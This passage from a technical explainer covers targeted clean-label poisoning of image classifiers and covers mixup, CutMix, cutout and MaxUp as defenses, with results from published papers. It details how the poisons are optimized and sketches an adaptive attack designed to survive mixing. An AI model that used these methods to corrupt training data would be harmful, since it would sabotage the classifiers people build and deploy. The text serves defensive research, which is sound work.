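# Mixup, CutMix and heavy data augmentation as defenses against targeted clean-label poisoning

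## Targeted clean-label poisoning and the augmentations used against it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the examples used to train a machine-learning model, but cannot change the finished model and often cannot change the inputs it later receives. People who build image classifiers often collect training examples from public websites, users or outside suppliers, in numbers too large for anyone to inspect carefully. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides poisoning attacks by aim into untargeted attacks, which damage a model's behavior across a wide range of inputs, and targeted attacks, which change its behavior on particular inputs.

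Targeted clean-label poisoning is a stealthy attack on a classifier's training data. The attacker picks one test image in advance and makes small changes to correctly labeled training images, so that the trained classifier mislabels the chosen image but otherwise behaves normally. In 2020 and 2021, researchers reported that these attacks succeed less often when the training procedure averages images together, pastes pieces of one into another, or alters them in some other way far more heavily than usual. These changes add little computation to training.

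### One airplane and 500 frogs

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship, airplane and frog. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular airplane from the test images as a frog. The airplane photo is the target image, and "frog" is the adversarial label. The attacker takes 500 of the training frogs, the base images, and adds a faint pattern to each. The altered images are the poisons, and their label, "frog", is still correct. The victim trains a network on all 50,000 images, including the poisons, sees nothing odd in its accuracy on held-out images, and deploys it. The attack succeeds if the network then labels that airplane a frog.

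In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used frog images to make a network misclassify airplane photos. The attacker does not alter the airplane photos. In a patch-trigger backdoor, by contrast, the attacker must also add a small patch to the test image to cause the error.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the attacker's task as a two-level optimization problem, with one minimization nested inside another. For a single target image it reads:

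$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The right-hand part describes how the victim trains the network. In it, $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image, $y_i$ is its label, and $N$ is the number of training images, 50,000 in the example. $F(x, \theta)$ is the network's output for an image $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the output fits the label and large when it does not. $\Delta_i$ is the perturbation that the attacker adds to the pixel values of image $i$. The victim looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training set, including the perturbed images. Those parameters depend on the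 perturbations, so they are written $\theta(\Delta)$.

The left-hand part is the attacker's objective. $x^t$ is the target image and $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial label, so the attacker wants the trained network to have a low loss on the airplane with the label "frog". The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the allowed perturbations, for which $\Delta_i$ is zero for all but $P$ of the images and no entry exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$.

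The airplane isn't in the victim's sum, so the attacker can affect how it is classified only by changing $\theta$ through 500 frog images that the victim is trying to classify correctly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 × 3 color channels), so the attacker has about 1.5 million numbers to set and can evaluate a setting exactly only by training a network on it. Solving the problem directly means differentiating through the whole training run, which Geiping and colleagues call intractable for deep networks. Working attacks therefore use a substitute objective. Feature-collision attacks make each poison resemble the target in the network's internal representation, polytope attacks surround the target there with several poisons, and gradient-matching attacks make the poisons push the weights in the direction that a mislabeled copy of the target would.

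### What the attacker may change and know

A much simpler attack would be to put the airplane itself into the training set with the label "frog", which a large network would memorize. The clean-label condition rules this out, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labeling. *MetaPoison* (2020), the first work to claim clean-label success against deep networks with random initial weights, explains that the attack is called "clean-label" because the poisons appear unmodified and correctly labeled. A person checking the 500 frogs would therefore approve their labels.

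Researchers usually enforce this with a perturbation bound, the $\varepsilon$ in the formula, which caps the largest change to any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most 8, and 16/255 allows 16. Geiping and colleagues use 16/255 for much of their CIFAR-10 work.

The bound only approximates what a human would notice. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-created several published attacks and found that some of the supposedly clean poisons were visibly damaged. A feature-collision attack with no hard bound made a cat image unrecognizable, and a polytope attack with a bound of 25.5/255 made an airplane image extremely noisy. Their benchmark limits every attack to 8/255.

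The budget is the number or percentage of training images that the attacker may perturb. In the running example it is 500 frog images, which are 1 percent of the training set and 10 percent of all the frog images. The percentage alone can mislead, because one of the benchmark tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues also allows 1 percent, but that is only 25 of 2,500 images.

How the victim trains matters at least as much. In from-scratch training, the network starts with random weights and learns everything from the poisoned data. In transfer learning, the victim starts with a pretrained network, then either trains a new classification layer or fine-tunes the whole network. When the victim freezes the earlier layers, an attacker who has a copy of them can calculate in advance how the finished classifier will represent both the airplane and the frogs. In from-scratch training, that representation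 doesn't exist yet, and the poisons help to form it. The term "end-to-end" in older papers can be confusing. Shafahi and colleagues use it for experiments in which every layer could change but the network began with pretrained weights, so those experiments count as transfer learning.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model when making the poisons. A black-box attacker does not, and has to make them on another model and hope they carry over. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the earlier clean-label attacks as purely white-box and sets out to make poisons for unknown models. When the victim trains from scratch, even a well-informed attacker cannot know the final weights, because they do not exist yet. Geiping and colleagues assume an intermediate case they call gray-box,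 in which the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its random starting weights, the order in which the victim will show it the images, or the random changes the victim will make to them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defense the victim uses and designs the poisons with that defense in mind.

Poison success is the share of trials in which the trained model gives the target image the adversarial label. Each trial consists of choosing a target, making the poisons, training a victim model on them and classifying the target. The attack also fails if the victim gives the target a different wrong label, so low poison success does not necessarily mean that the target is classified correctly. Researchers run few trials because each requires training a network. Geiping and colleagues typically make poisons for 10 random cases and test each set on 8 newly initialized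 networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues run 100 trials for most tests, with random targets and base images.

Targeted poisoning can succeed often while barely changing accuracy on other inputs. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked a dog-or-fish classifier trained by transfer learning, its overall test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percent from 99.5 percent, so a victim who checked only overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack.

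### Ordinary and heavy augmentation

Data augmentation randomly changes the training images each time the network trains on them, so it rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. Ordinary augmentation consists of crops and flips. The standard recipe for CIFAR-10, given in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017), pads every side of the image with 4 zero-valued pixels to make it 40 × 40, crops a random 32 × 32 window, and mirrors the result left to right half the time. The 81 possible windows, each mirrored or not, give 162 versions of each image, all with the original label. Crops and flips are so common that the main test of augmentation as a defense, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), uses them as its baseline.

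The heavier methods that Borgnia and colleagues tested against poisons were originally developed to make classifiers more accurate on clean images. This is a large part of their appeal as defenses, because a victim might already want to use them.

**mixup.** Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train the network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

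To be mixed, a label has to be a list of numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A mixed label then splits its total of 1 between two classes. The victim draws a new weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each time from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely. With a small $\alpha$, most draws land near 0 or 1, so most mixed images look almost like one of the two original images, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, mixup approaches ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, mixup with $\alpha = 1$ lowered the test error of one 18-layer network from 5.6 to 4.2 percent.

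Nothing restricts the average to two images. With a mixture width of $k$ the victim computes

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j y_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j = 1$$

The weights now come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two weights. Borgnia and colleagues set its parameter to 1, which makes every set of weights that sums to 1 equally likely. Each image then contributes half of the mixture on average when $k = 2$, and a quarter when $k = 4$. Zhang and colleagues tried mixing three or more images in preliminary experiments but dropped the idea because it took more computation and did not improve accuracy further. Their finding about accuracy does not settle whether mixing more images is useful as a defense.

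**Cutout.** This method, from DeVries and Taylor, blanks out a square:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x, \qquad \tilde{y} = y$$

$M$ is a mask, a grid of ones with a square of zeros, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The label doesn't change, however much of the object the square covers. On CIFAR-10 the square is 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image when it lies entirely inside it. DeVries and Taylor choose the square's center at random and let the square extend past the image's edge, which they found critical to good accuracy. Their explanation is that the network also needs some examples with most of the image visible. Cutout reduced an 18-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 from 4.72 to 3.99 percent when added to crops and flips.

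**CutMix.** Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that cutout wastes the pixels it deletes. They fill the hole with the corresponding patch of a second image, and divide the label according to area:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$$

The victim first draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, which sets the size of the box. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the box measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so its area is a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image. The box's center is random, so it may extend past the border. If it does, the code of Yun and colleagues trims the box, rounds its edges to whole pixels and recalculates $\lambda$ from the area the patch covers before mixing the labels. On a much larger network, CutMix reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 3.85 to 2.88 percent, while mixup reduced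 it to 3.09 percent and cutout to 3.10 percent.

**MaxUp.** The last method is a rule for choosing among augmented copies, and it needs some other augmentation to produce them. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, make $m$ random copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_m$ of each training image and train only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le m} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}_j, \theta)\Big]$$

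Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training images. MaxUp minimizes the largest loss among the copies, rather than the average loss as standard augmentation would. The victim has to run the network on all $m$ copies to find the one with the largest loss, but computes the gradient, which takes more computation, only for that copy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Gong and colleagues used four CutMix copies per image. Borgnia and colleagues used four cutout copies in their defensive version.

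### The same poison under each method

Take one of the 500 poisons and follow a single pixel value. In the clean frog the red channel of that pixel stands at 120. The attacker has used the whole of a 16/255 bound and raised it to 136. During training, mixup happens to pair the poison with a clean photo of a ship, whose value at the same place is 40, and the weights come out as 0.7 for the poison and 0.3 for the ship. The mixed pixel is

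0.7 × 136 + 0.3 × 40 = 107.2

If the frog image had been clean, the result would have been 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 40 = 96. Mixing therefore leaves 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 of the attacker's 16 steps. The same scaling applies at every pixel, so the pattern still covers the whole image at 70 percent of its strength, with a ship showing through. The frog label is also scaled to 0.7, and the ship label gets the remaining 0.3.

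Such a partner is typical, because at a budget of 1 percent, a randomly chosen partner for a poison is clean about 99 percent of the time and belongs to another class about 90 percent of the time. When the partner is a clean frog, the pattern weakens just as much, but the label remains entirely "frog". If four images were mixed at equal weights, only 4 of the 16 steps would be left, and the poison would contribute a quarter of the label.

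CutMix instead replaces a box in the frog image with pixels from the ship. With $\lambda = 0.7$ the box should measure 32 × √0.3, or about 17.5 pixels, on each side. If its center falls in the middle of the picture, rounding gives an 18 × 18 box, which covers 324 of the 1,024 pixels, or 31.6 percent. Inside the box, our pixel would take the ship's value of 40 and lose the perturbation entirely, while outside it the pixel would stay at 136 and keep all 16 steps of the perturbation. The label becomes 0.684 frog and 0.316 ship, slightly off the 0.7 and 0.3 of the original draw.

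If the patch's center is near a corner, two pixels in from both edges, the same draw of $\lambda$ leaves a patch of only 11 × 11 pixels after trimming, and the label is 0.882 frog. The roles can also be reversed, with a patch of the poison pasted into the ship image. The victim then trains on a small piece of the poison, with its pixel values unchanged, in an image labeled mostly "ship".

Cutout with its hole fully inside the frame would erase the perturbation from 256 pixels, leave it intact on the other 768, and keep the label 100 percent frog. For MaxUp, suppose the victim makes four such copies of the poison, each with the hole in a different place, and the network's losses on them are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. Of the four, only the copy with the highest loss, 0.9, affects the weights in that step. The next time the victim trains on this poison, the holes will be elsewhere and the weights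 will have changed, so the attacker cannot predict which parts of the pattern the network will train on.

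## Feature-collision and polytope poisons when training images are mixed

Most of an image classifier's layers turn pixels into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Feature-collision and polytope attacks manipulate the features. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, these attacks suit transfer learning, because a victim who freezes the pretrained layers gets the same features that the attacker computed.

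### Poison Frogs: giving a frog the airplane's features

Write $f(x)$ for the features of an image $x$. Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $x_b$ and look for a poison $x_p$ that solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(x^t)\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|x - x_b\|_2^2$$

The first term is small when the poison has nearly the same features as the target image $x^t$. The second is small when the poison's pixels stay close to those of the base image, and the constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A deep network's features can change a lot when the pixels change very little, so an image can look like a frog and still have an airplane's features.

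The algorithm alternates between a gradient step, which changes the pixels to move the features toward the target's, and a second step, which pulls each pixel part of the way back to its original value. If the gradient step gives $\hat{x}$ and the step size is $\eta$, the new image is $(\hat{x} + \eta\beta x_b)/(1 + \eta\beta)$. With $\eta\beta = 0.25$, a pixel that started at 120 and rose to 125 would drop back to 124. Shafahi and colleagues also tried a hard limit of 2/255 on each pixel instead of the penalty, and the attack on their dog-or-fish classifier worked just as well.

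We can see why this fools the last layer in a network with only two features, where every image is a point on a plane. The clean training frogs lie at (2, 1) and (2, 5), and the clean training airplanes at (8, 1) and (8, 5). The target airplane, which is not in the training set, lies at (6, 1). The last layer divides the plane with a straight line. Many lines separate the two classes, but long training tends toward the one that leaves the widest gap on both sides. Here that is the vertical line x = 5, so the target is on the airplane side.

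Now the attacker adds a poison frog with features (5.6, 1). Its label is "frog", so the line has to pass to its right. The line with the widest gap is then at 6.8, halfway between the poison and the airplanes, which puts the target on the frog side.

The poison has to get close to the target but doesn't have to match it exactly. If the victim used a different network that placed the poison at (3.6, 1), the line would move only to 5.8 and the target would keep its correct label. The attack therefore depends heavily on knowing the victim's network.

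In the dog-or-fish test, Shafahi and colleagues trained a new last layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and a single poison, and repeated this for 1,099 targets. Every attack succeeded, and the victim's median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6 percent. The boundary between the classes rotated by 23 degrees on average. They attribute the 100 percent success rate to the layer having more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), which lets it fit every image, including the poison. They caution that this rate is not generally achievable in transfer learning.

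A single poison failed when every layer could change, because the early layers moved the poison's features back among those of the frogs while the target airplane's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by blending the target, at 30 percent opacity, into each of 50 different base images before optimizing them. With a bird as the target and dogs as the poisons, the attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time. In these runs, retraining moved the target's features into the poisons' class and barely changed the last layer's boundary.

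### Convex Polytope: surrounding the airplane

Zhu and colleagues saw two problems with feature collision. First, matching hundreds or thousands of features at once is so strict a constraint that the optimizer often leaves visible traces of the target in the poison. In one example, almost a whole fish appeared in a picture of a hook. Second, poisons that collide with the target in one network often don't in another.

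Their attack relaxes the demand. It uses several poisons and requires only that some weighted average of their features match the target's. For $P$ poisons and $S$ substitute networks, which the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's unknown one, the objective is

$$\min_{\{c_{s,j}\},\,\{x_p^{(j)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\big\| f_s(x^t) - \sum_{j=1}^{P} c_{s,j}\, f_s(x_p^{(j)}) \big\|^2}{\|f_s(x^t)\|^2}$$

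$$\text{subject to} \quad c_{s,j} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{P} c_{s,j} = 1, \quad \|x_p^{(j)} - x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The coefficients $c_{s,j}$ are the weights of the average and may differ between substitute networks. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops any one network from dominating the sum. When the loss reaches zero, the target lies inside a convex polytope, the shape whose corners are the poisons.

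On the plane, put three poison frogs at (6, 0), (6, 2) and (3, 1). The target at (6, 1) is halfway between the first two, so coefficients of ½, ½ and 0 bring the loss to zero, although none of the poisons is at the target and one is three units away. Suppose the layer's score $g$ is positive for frogs and negative for airplanes. Because the layer is linear, the target's score is the same average of the poisons' scores:

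$$g(6,1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(6,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(6,2)$$

If both poisons on the right have positive scores, so does the target. Zhu and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. The region where a linear layer chooses "frog" is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so it contains every weighted average of the points in it. They also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "frog" and the target something else. One such classifier has a boundary perpendicular to the shortest line from the target to the polytope. The guarantee requires the victim to classify the poisons correctly, and Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the victim fit its small dataset completely.

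The attacker again alternates between two steps, first finding the best coefficients for the current poisons, then holding those coefficients fixed while taking one gradient step on the pixels and clipping any change beyond $\varepsilon$. In the main test, five poisoned ships among 500 fine-tuning images were meant to make the victim network classify a frog as a ship. The attacker used 18 substitute networks and a bound of 25.5/255. Feature collision succeeded on at most half of the 50 targets for every victim network, while Convex Polytope succeeded on nearly half or more for most networks.

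### Bullseye Polytope: moving the airplane to the middle

Once the target is anywhere inside the polytope, the loss above is zero and the optimizer has no reason to continue. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, argue that the target therefore tends to end up close to the boundary, where a small difference between the substitute networks and the victim's can put it outside. Their remedy is to fix every coefficient at $1/P$:

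$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\big\| f_s(x^t) - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} f_s(x_p^{(j)}) \big\|^2}{\|f_s(x^t)\|^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p^{(j)} - x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The loss now falls to zero only when the target is at the poisons' center of mass. The three poisons in the drawing don't meet this condition, because their center is (5, 1), one unit left of the target. Shifting all three one unit right, to (7, 0), (7, 2) and (4, 1), puts their center on the target.

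The shift matters when the victim's network differs a little from the attacker's. Suppose the victim's network places the target at (7.2, 1) and leaves everything else where it was. With the Convex Polytope poisons, the widest-gap line is at 7, so the network correctly classifies the target as an airplane. With the Bullseye Polytope poisons, the line is at 7.5, so the network still misclassifies it as a frog.

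Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed coefficients to test whether the improvement came from centering or just from fixing the coefficients in advance. The attack generally succeeded more often when the coefficients were more even, especially against unfamiliar networks. Convex Polytope's own coefficients were uneven, with some poisons contributing little. Averaged over eight victim networks, the best versions of Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by 7 to 8 percentage points when only the last layer was trainable and by nearly 27 when every layer was.

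Skipping the search for coefficients also makes the attack much faster to compute. In the last-layer experiments, 4,000 rounds of optimization took 47 minutes on average, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope. The attacker can therefore make more poisons. In a shortened run of 800 rounds, raising the number of poisons from 3 to 10 increased their success rate from 28 to 57.75 percent.

### When a poison enters only as part of a mixture

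All three attacks assume that the victim trains on each poison whole. Suppose instead that the victim averages pairs of images at equal weights and, for the moment, that a mixture's features are the average of the two images' features. A clean frog mixed with an airplane then has a horizontal position of (2 + 8)/2 = 5 and a label that is half frog and half airplane. The feature-collision poison at (5.6, 1), mixed with an airplane, has a horizontal position of 6.8 and the same label.

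Without mixing, the last layer only had to keep each training image on the correct side of the line, so one poison could push the line from 5 to 6.8 without putting any clean image on the wrong side. Divided labels prevent this because the loss on a half-and-half mixture is lowest when the layer rates frog and airplane as equally likely at that point. If poisons make up a tenth of the frogs, the loss is lowest with the line at 5 for nine out of ten frog-airplane mixtures, and with the line at 6.8 for the rest. The best compromise is slightly to the right of 5, so the target at 6 is still classified as an airplane.

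This argument works on a plane, where a line can't satisfy both groups of mixtures. A real last layer has far more room. The one in the dog-or-fish test had enough weights to give every training image exactly the score that matches its label. If features really did average, that layer would also be right about every mixture. Writing $y_i$ for the label as a number, 1 for frog and 0 for airplane, and $g$ now for a score on that scale:

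$$g\big(\lambda f(x_i) + (1-\lambda) f(x_j)\big) = \lambda\, g(f(x_i)) + (1-\lambda)\, g(f(x_j)) = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

A layer that fits all the original images, including the poisons, would also fit all the mixtures and would still mislabel the target. In a network with many features, mixing can therefore protect the victim only if training on mixtures stops short of this exact fit, or if a mixture's features differ from the average of its source images' features.

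The mixed image's features almost certainly differ from the average, because a deep network is not linear in its pixels. The attacker tuned the perturbation for one unmixed image. At half strength and with a ship showing through, the same pattern may no longer shift the features toward the airplane's. The poison's mixtures would then have features similar to those of a clean frog's mixtures, and the poison would not affect the line. With CutMix, the pasted piece of another photo also changes the features.

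A polytope attack can still work if mixing neutralizes one of its poisons. Suppose mixing neutralizes the Bullseye Polytope poison at (7, 2) and leaves the other two in place. The widest-gap line now runs diagonally, through the points whose coordinates add up to 8. The target's coordinates add up to 7, so it stays on the frog side.

### The 2021 test

The 2020 paper by Borgnia and colleagues tested mixing against gradient-matching poisons and backdoors, but not against attacks on features. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) extended that work to feature collision and Convex Polytope. They ran both attacks in Schwarzschild and colleagues' software framework and report using its settings. In that framework's transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, the victim starts from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The victim replaces the last layer,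 freezes the others, and trains the new layer for 40 epochs (passes through the data).

For comparison, Borgnia and colleagues also tested two filtering defenses, which try to find the poisons by their features and remove them before the victim retrains. Spectral signatures discards the images that lie furthest along the main direction in which the features vary. Activation clustering clusters the features, on the assumption that poisons will group together. The table gives the poison success for each defense over 20 trials.

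| Attack | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 70% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 90% | 75% | 70% | 50% |

Both kinds of mixing reduced feature-collision successes from 16 in 20 to 1 in 20, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance even in this small sample. The best filter still let 9 attacks through. The test does not show that mixing stops feature collision completely, because one success in 20 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 20 percent.

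The evidence on Convex Polytope is weaker. Under mixup, successes fell from 19 to 14. If the trials are independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 9 times in 100 even if mixup had no effect. Under CutMix, successes fell to 10, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. But CutMix and mixup differ by only four successes, too few to establish that CutMix works better against this attack.

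Borgnia and colleagues conclude that augmentation reduces Convex Polytope's success more than the other defenses do. Mixup's advantage over activation clustering is a single trial, with 14 attacks succeeding against mixup and 15 against activation clustering. CutMix beat activation clustering by five trials, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. Mixing has a practical advantage over the filters because the victim can apply it during ordinary training and does not have to retrain after removing suspicious images. Borgnia and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for these runs, so it is unclear how much accuracy each defense sacrificed in this setting.

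The undefended rates are also puzzling. Borgnia and colleagues say they followed the same benchmark as Schwarzschild and colleagues, who measured only 22 percent for feature collision and 33 percent for Convex Polytope in their white-box transfer test.

### Are surrounding poisons really sturdier?

Borgnia and colleagues attribute the gap between the two attacks to how the attacker makes the poisons. They think feature-collision poisons are easy to disturb because they are independent of one another, and that the Convex Polytope attack is more robust because its poisons form a shape around the target.

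Zhu and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar networks gives this some support. Suppose feature collision works when the target's features are within some distance $\rho$ of the nearest poison, and Convex Polytope works when they are within $\rho$ of any point in the polytope. The second region is larger, so if mixing shifts features in roughly the way that a change of network does, Convex Polytope should tolerate more mixing.

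However, the independence of feature-collision poisons could just as easily help the attacker. When 25 of them all sit near the target, each can cause the misclassification alone, so a disturbance has to neutralize nearly all of them. Polytope poisons depend on one another, and displacing just one can leave the target outside the polytope. The mathematical guarantee is especially fragile because it requires the target to be inside. Twenty-five points span at most 24 dimensions, so in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any random shift puts the target outside their polytope. Convex Polytope's advantage under mixing must therefore come from the target staying close to the polytope, not strictly inside it.

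Convex Polytope lost more of its success than feature collision did when Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained the victim models with ordinary augmentation and a different optimizer. The polytope's shape therefore does not protect the attack against every change to training, though it may still help against mixing.

The explanation by Borgnia and colleagues is plausible, but the DP-InstaHide experiment can't confirm it, because it measures only whether the target ends up with the adversarial label. The results would look the same if Convex Polytope simply produced stronger poisons. A direct test would record the features of the mixed poisons and check how far they move from the positions the attacker intended. It would also compare the attacks at equal undefended success rates, since Convex Polytope started 15 points higher.

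### Bullseye Polytope and attackers who expect mixing

Borgnia and colleagues describe Bullseye Polytope in their review of earlier attacks but did not test mixing against it. This omission is important because Bullseye Polytope was by far the strongest attack in the white-box transfer test of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 85 percent success on CIFAR-10. If poisons that surround the target are harder to disturb, poisons with the target at their center should be harder still. In that case, the 50 to 70 percent success of Convex Polytope under mixing may understate what an attacker can do.

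The attackers in these trials also didn't know that the victim would mix images. Borgnia and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only for gradient matching. An adaptive feature-space attack would not be hard to design. At each step, the attacker could mix every poison with several random images and optimize the average result, instead of optimizing the features of the unmixed poison.

Bullseye Polytope already does something similar with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Aghakhani and colleagues average each poison's features over several random versions of every substitute network. Using three versions instead of one raised success by 8.5 percent when the victim retrained every layer, and the attack was still 12 times faster than Convex Polytope. Averaging over random mixtures as well could therefore be fast enough to be practical. It is an open question whether small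 perturbations can steer the features of that many different mixtures at once, since each extra mixture adds another condition that the same pixels must meet.

Later researchers tested other defenses against Bullseye Polytope. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) reports that EPIC, a defense that drops suspicious examples during training, reduced the attack's success rate to 1 percent when the attacker knew the pretrained network. EPIC also reduced the success rate of feature collision from 40 percent to zero over 20 poisoned datasets, in a version of the attack that used a soft penalty on the perturbations instead of a strict bound.

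In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), the defender creates poisons during training so that the network learns to resist them. This defense reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 80 percent to zero when the victim fine-tuned the network, but clean accuracy fell from 91.93 to 88.49 percent and training took almost four times as long. These results don't measure Bullseye Polytope's success against mixup or CutMix.

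## Gradient-matching poisons under mixing and worst-case augmentation

Feature-space attacks rely on a pretrained network, which a victim who trains from scratch doesn't use. Geiping and colleagues measured how much this matters by running three attack objectives in the same software on CIFAR-10, with a 1 percent poison budget and a 16/255 bound on perturbations. Against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, the feature-collision objective succeeded in 1.25 percent of trials, the Bullseye Polytope objective in 3.75 percent, and their own gradient-matching objective in 90 percent. The feature-space objectives did much better against a six-layer network (52.5 and 78.75 percent), though that test also allowed perturbations twice as large.

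Gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, is therefore the harder test for a victim who trains from scratch and can apply heavy augmentation throughout.

### Pushing the weights toward the wrong label

A network learns in small steps. At each step the victim computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. If the target airplane were in the training set with the label "frog", its gradient would move the weights toward that mistake. The attacker can't put it there. But the gradient from a frog image depends on the frog's pixels, so the attacker can look for small pixel changes that make the frogs' gradients resemble the mislabeled airplane's. Write $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the gradient of the adversarial loss, which is the loss on the airplane with the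 label "frog", and $g_1, \dots, g_P$ for the gradients from the $P$ correctly labeled poisons. The attacker wants the poisons' average gradient to match the airplane's:

$$g_{\text{adv}} \approx \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_P}{P}$$

If the two sides matched at every setting of the weights $\theta$ that the network passes through, the poisons would have the same effect as the mislabeled airplane.

Suppose the network had only two weights and the gradient of the adversarial loss, computed on the airplane mislabeled as a frog, were (3, 4). A small training step changes that loss by roughly minus the step size times the dot product of this gradient and the training images' summed gradient. If the clean frogs' gradients add up to (4, −3.5), the dot product is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3.5 = −2, so a step of size 0.01 raises the adversarial loss by about 0.02 and makes the network slightly less likely to classify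 the airplane as a frog. If the attacker's pixel changes turn the sum into (4, −1), the dot product becomes 12 − 4 = 8, and the same step lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.08. The network still learns about frogs from the poisons, because training on them also lowers the loss on frogs labeled "frog".

Gradients are much longer at some stages of training than at others, so Geiping and colleagues consider an exact match infeasible. They match only the direction, by minimizing

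$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{poi}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}, \qquad g_{\text{poi}} = g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_P$$

The fraction divides the dot product of the two gradients by the product of their lengths, so it is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-weight example, the perturbation raises the cosine from −0.08 to 0.39, so $\mathcal{B}$ falls from 1.08 to 0.61. Making the frogs' gradient ten times shorter would not change the cosine or $\mathcal{B}$.

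Ignoring gradient length helps because a trained network already classifies the frogs well, so their gradients are short, while the mislabeled airplane's gradient is long. When Geiping and colleagues penalized the ordinary distance between the gradients instead of the angle, poison success fell from 91.25 to 61.25 percent. Penalizing distance worked better only on very thin versions of ResNet-18, with a base width under 16 instead of the usual 64.

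They also show when matching directions is enough. Write $g$ for the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $\gamma$ for the angle between $g$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$, and $\alpha$ for the step size. If a constant $H$ limits how quickly $g_{\text{adv}}$ can change as the weights move, then one step of training gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma + \alpha^2 H \|g\|^2$$

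The adversarial loss therefore falls whenever

$$\alpha H < \frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g\|}\cos\gamma$$

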